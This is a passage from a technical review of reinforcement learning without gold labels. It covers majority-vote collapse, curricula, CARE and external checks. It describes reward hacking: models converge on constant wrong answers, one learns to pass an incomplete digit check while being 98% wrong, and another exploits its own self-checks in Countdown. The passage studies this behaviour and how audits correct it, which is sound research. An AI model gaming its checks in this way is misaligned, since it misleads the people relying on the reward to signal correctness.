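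This loss may matter less than it seems. Wilson and colleagues point out that adaptive optimisers, which rescale each step according to the size of recent gradients, largely cancel a constant shrinkage of the update. Shafayat and colleagues used such an optimiser. But the shrinkage probably grows as the model moves further from its labeller, and the lost parts of the update may concern the questions the model is just learning to solve.

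The measurement also describes a single step of a run that trained on current votes rather than stored labels. Shafayat and colleagues trained another model on stored labels, and its accuracy didn't suffer noticeably. The stability of stored labels therefore seems worth the weaker update for long training on thousands of questions. Current votes have the advantage in a short run with a labelled set for early stopping.

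A compromise is to refresh the stored labels from time to time. As with the slowly changing teachers for image classifiers, the best refresh rate probably depends on how long training will last.

### Easier questions first

Shafayat and colleagues expected collapse to come sooner on hard questions, because a constant answer is much easier to learn than a real solution to them. They therefore trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 questions. One version ranked difficulty by the untrained model's accuracy, which requires gold labels, and the other by the model's agreement rate, which doesn't. Both versions trained for three passes without reward hacking and reached accuracy comparable to gold-label training on all of DAPO.

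They describe the easier questions once as preventing reward hacking and once as delaying it, and the experiment can't settle which is right. Three passes through a third of the questions take as many steps as one pass through all of them, about 1,090 with their usual batch size of 16. When the model trained on all of DAPO, accuracy had peaked by step 600. The easier questions therefore postponed the decline by at least about 500 steps, but we don't know whether accuracy would have declined with more passes.

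Ranking questions by agreement removes those with split votes, where the majority answer is least dependable and where, in Ding's theory, a shared push can grow. But if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the question ranks among the easiest. Such a question does little direct harm at first. A question with fifteen identical wrong answers and one right one does more harm, because it passes the filter and training then heavily penalises the right answer.

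Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the easiest third of the questions, whereas a full curriculum would move on to harder ones later. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a model that has mastered easy questions can then train safely on its votes about hard ones.

### Votes across wordings, models and reasoning paths

Some methods make the vote harder to win with an accidental mistake. Co-Reward, one of the methods in He and colleagues' survey, asks each question in two wordings, $x$ and $x'$, and gives a response with final answer $a$ the reward

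$$r = \mathbf{1}[a = \mathrm{maj}(x)] + \mathbf{1}[a = \mathrm{maj}(x')]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. Suppose the original wording of the divisor question elects 24, and "How many whole numbers divide 360 without a remainder?" elects 18. Responses of 24 and 18 both earn 1, so they have the same advantage, and only the responses of 12 and 20 lose out. If both wordings elect 24, it earns 2 and everything else earns 0.

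The method therefore gives less support to answers that depend on the wording. It doesn't help with a misconception that the model repeats however the question is phrased, and a model that answers 1 to every question in every wording still gets the maximum reward.

Voting across several models reduces the influence of any one model's mistakes, but different models share many errors, as the measurements before training showed. When only one model trains, the frozen voters work partly like a set of stored labels. If all the models train on the joint vote, they can converge on a wrong answer together, and their agreement is then no better evidence of correctness than agreement among one model's samples.

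A method called CoVo uses the reasoning instead, measuring how steadily each response heads towards its final answer (consistency) and how much it wavers between answers on the way (volatility). It represents each response as a vector, with consistency as the length and volatility as the angle. The reward is the length of the average vector among responses with the same final answer, plus a bonus. For two responses that each have a consistency of 0.8, the average vector has length 0.8 if their angles are the same, but 0.69 if their angles differ by 60 degrees.

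CoVo favours answers that the model reaches in similar ways, but a model could earn a high reward by stating an answer immediately and never reconsidering. He and colleagues compared five rewards, but not Co-Reward, panel votes or CoVo, so their results don't show how much longer training would last with one of these. As long as the models being trained also supply the votes, these methods are more likely to delay collapse than to prevent it.

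### Gold labels for some questions

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong pseudo-labels cause the collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with gold labels, with majority votes, and with majority votes after removing every question on which the vote was wrong. When they kept all the majority votes, the labels became steadily less accurate before the models' accuracy, which had been rising, fell rapidly. Training remained stable when they removed the questions with wrong votes.

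This is strong evidence that wrong votes drive the collapse, even though their effects mostly cancel in early steps. Removing them also keeps the model from learning to give the same answer to every question. If the answer 1 starts winning votes on questions where it is wrong, those questions drop out of training and can't reinforce it. But removing every wrong vote requires a gold label for every question, so it isn't a practical fix.

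With a limited budget, the choice of questions matters. Wang and colleagues score each question by the difference between the advantages $A_j$ that gold labels would give its responses and the advantages $\tilde A_j$ that the vote gives them:

$$s = \sqrt{\sum_j \big(A_j - \tilde A_j\big)^2}$$

They call this score the corrective advantage gap. For the divisor question, where 24 is right, sixteen responses give these values:

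| Final answers | Corrective advantage gap |
|---|---|
| 24 nine times, 18 seven | 0 |
| 18 nine times, 24 seven | 8.0 |
| 18 nine times, 24 four, 12 twice, 20 once | 7.3 |
| 18 nine times, 12 seven | 4.0 |
| 18 sixteen times | 0 |

A gold label helps most when the vote is wrong but many responses are right, because those responses are then rewarded instead of penalized. In the last row, the label would replace the model's wrong answer with the right one, but the model would learn nothing from it because GRPO would have no right response to reinforce.

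When Wang and colleagues labeled the questions with the largest gaps, accuracy improved more than when they labeled the same number of questions chosen at random or by how the answers were distributed. Training still collapsed under those other strategies, so a fixed share of gold labels doesn't guarantee stability.

The gap can't be computed before the label is known, so their practical method, CARE, predicts it. At each step:

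1. A small classifier estimates the chance that each majority answer is right, from the model's internal activations, the lengths of the responses and the way the answers are split.
2. CARE keeps the votes that seem most reliable and weights their advantages by this estimate.
3. A second classifier predicts the gap for the remaining questions, and CARE buys gold labels for those with the highest predictions.
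4. CARE discards the rest.
5. The new labels train the language model and both classifiers.

With gold labels for 20% of the questions, CARE consistently beat majority voting on mathematics and logic problems and came much closer to the results of training with all the gold labels. One pass through DAPO would need about 3,500 labels at that rate, twenty times as many as Shafayat and colleagues used for early stopping. The labels let CARE correct the model's mistakes during training, while early stopping only limits the damage.

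The classifiers also keep learning from new gold labels as the model changes, so their reliability estimates don't depend only on the model's earlier behaviour. If a signal stops predicting correctness, the classifiers can give it less weight.

Two features of the study make the benefit harder to judge. Its stated aim is to maximise each run's peak accuracy, which can hide a later decline. Wang and colleagues also got strong gains when they ignored all the votes and trained only on the gold labels for the questions with the largest gaps. Part of the improvement over majority voting therefore comes from ordinary learning from labels, and the unlabelled questions may contribute less than that comparison suggests.

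### Checks outside the model

For some tasks, a program can check an answer directly. A few lines of code can count the divisors of 360 and return 24, regardless of how many responses give 18. He and colleagues describe several training methods that rely on such checks. LADDER trains on integrals, which are hard to solve but easy to test numerically. Absolute Zero runs programs to obtain correct reference solutions, and AlphaProof trained on millions of problems in a formal language in which software can verify every step of a proof.

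Checking answers with a calculation or a compiler removes the particular cause of collapse in majority voting, because the model can't change the result by becoming more confident. He and colleagues argue that such checks stay equally reliable as models improve, since a compiler doesn't get worse on more sophisticated programs.

Even a fixed external check can be incomplete. Tests for a program cover only some inputs, and a proof checker confirms the formal statement, which may not match the original question. If the model writes the checking code itself, running it removes calculation mistakes but not a misreading of the question.

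Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, on a task with such a gap. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, giving a twelve-digit answer, but the check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that the model could copy, with the right ending and a wrong beginning.

They then trained the model with GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 responses. Some runs included audits, which revealed whether an accepted response was correct. The table gives averages over five runs for the trained models.

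| Training | Audits per run | Accepted by the check | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Check only | 0 | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Check and audits of a quarter of accepted responses | 72 | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Check and audits of all accepted responses | 293 | 98.9% | 97.2% |

When trained on the check alone, the model learned to produce answers that almost always passed and were almost always wrong. The check never changed, so this failure can happen even when the signal doesn't change with the model.

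In simulations with simpler models, the change in correctness depended on what share of accepted answers were wrong at the start of training. When 10% were wrong, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, much as in majority-vote training, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. Accepted errors add to the reward gradient in proportion to their share, so they tend to spread faster as they become more common.

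The correction uses audits to estimate the gradient $h$ of the probability of accepted errors. If $g$ is the gradient of the probability of acceptance, each update also moves the parameters in the direction

$$-\left(h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right)$$

This makes accepted errors less likely. The subtraction inside the brackets removes the part that would also change how often the check accepts a response, so right answers have to replace the errors. Final results were equally good without the subtraction, with 96.1% correct when a quarter of the accepted responses were audited and 98.4% when all were, but correctness rose more slowly at first.

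Seventy-two audits is a small number, but the run had only 320 responses. The prompts also offered one obvious shortcut, copying the hint, so each audit that caught this copying helped against many similar errors. A model that makes many unrelated mistakes would probably need more audits. The numbers aren't directly comparable with those for CARE, because an audit applies to one response, while a reference answer applies to every response to a question.

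### When the model does the checking

He et al. support their case for external checks with an experiment on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 4, 6 and 7 can reach 34 with 4 × 7 + 6. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. Each model proposed an expression and then, in response to a second prompt, judged whether it was correct.

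Their description leaves some doubt about the source of the reward. They write that a program with the true scoring rule computed the reward scores, but they also call the model's verdict the reward used during training. The results fit only the second reading. If the program had supplied the reward, reward accuracy would have been 100%, the wording of the checking prompt wouldn't have mattered, and a separate comparison run with true scores would have been pointless. The program must have supplied the measurements, as well as the rewards for that comparison run.

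The Countdown reward is therefore a label-free signal from the model itself, closer to P(True) than to running code. It still worked much better than rewarding the average log-probability of a response. Around step 200, reward accuracy fell as the model began to exploit its own checks, but accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the true score kept rising.

Coin flips would achieve 50% accuracy, so the reward may have been weak for much of the run. If the reward was right 60% of the time and its errors were random, it would deliver 20% of the gold update. That can be enough for steady progress, provided the errors don't favour one kind of wrong answer.

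The quality of the judge made a large difference. Qwen3-1.7B, which had further training to follow instructions, rose from above 60% accuracy to above 80% with either of two checking prompts. The base model improved with only one of them. These results suggest that a model's own verdict can be a safer training target than its confidence when checking is much easier than solving, but the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would last through a much longer run.

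### Tasks without a check

A short program can score every answer in Countdown, so training on it didn't need the model's judgement. Tasks without such a program, such as judging a legal argument or a historical explanation, are harder. Researchers can check a forecast only after the event, and confirming a medical diagnosis may take further tests or months of observation. Software can confirm a mathematical proof written in a formal language, but not one in ordinary prose. For tasks like these, researchers have to pay for expert labels or rely on a model's opinion.

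Ordinary text offers a partial substitute. He and colleagues describe methods that hide the next words of a document and reward the model for predicting them, sometimes after reasoning about them. The model's growing confidence doesn't change the text, and text on law, medicine and history is plentiful. But the reward measures agreement with what someone wrote, so when a misconception is common in the documents, the model is rewarded for repeating it.
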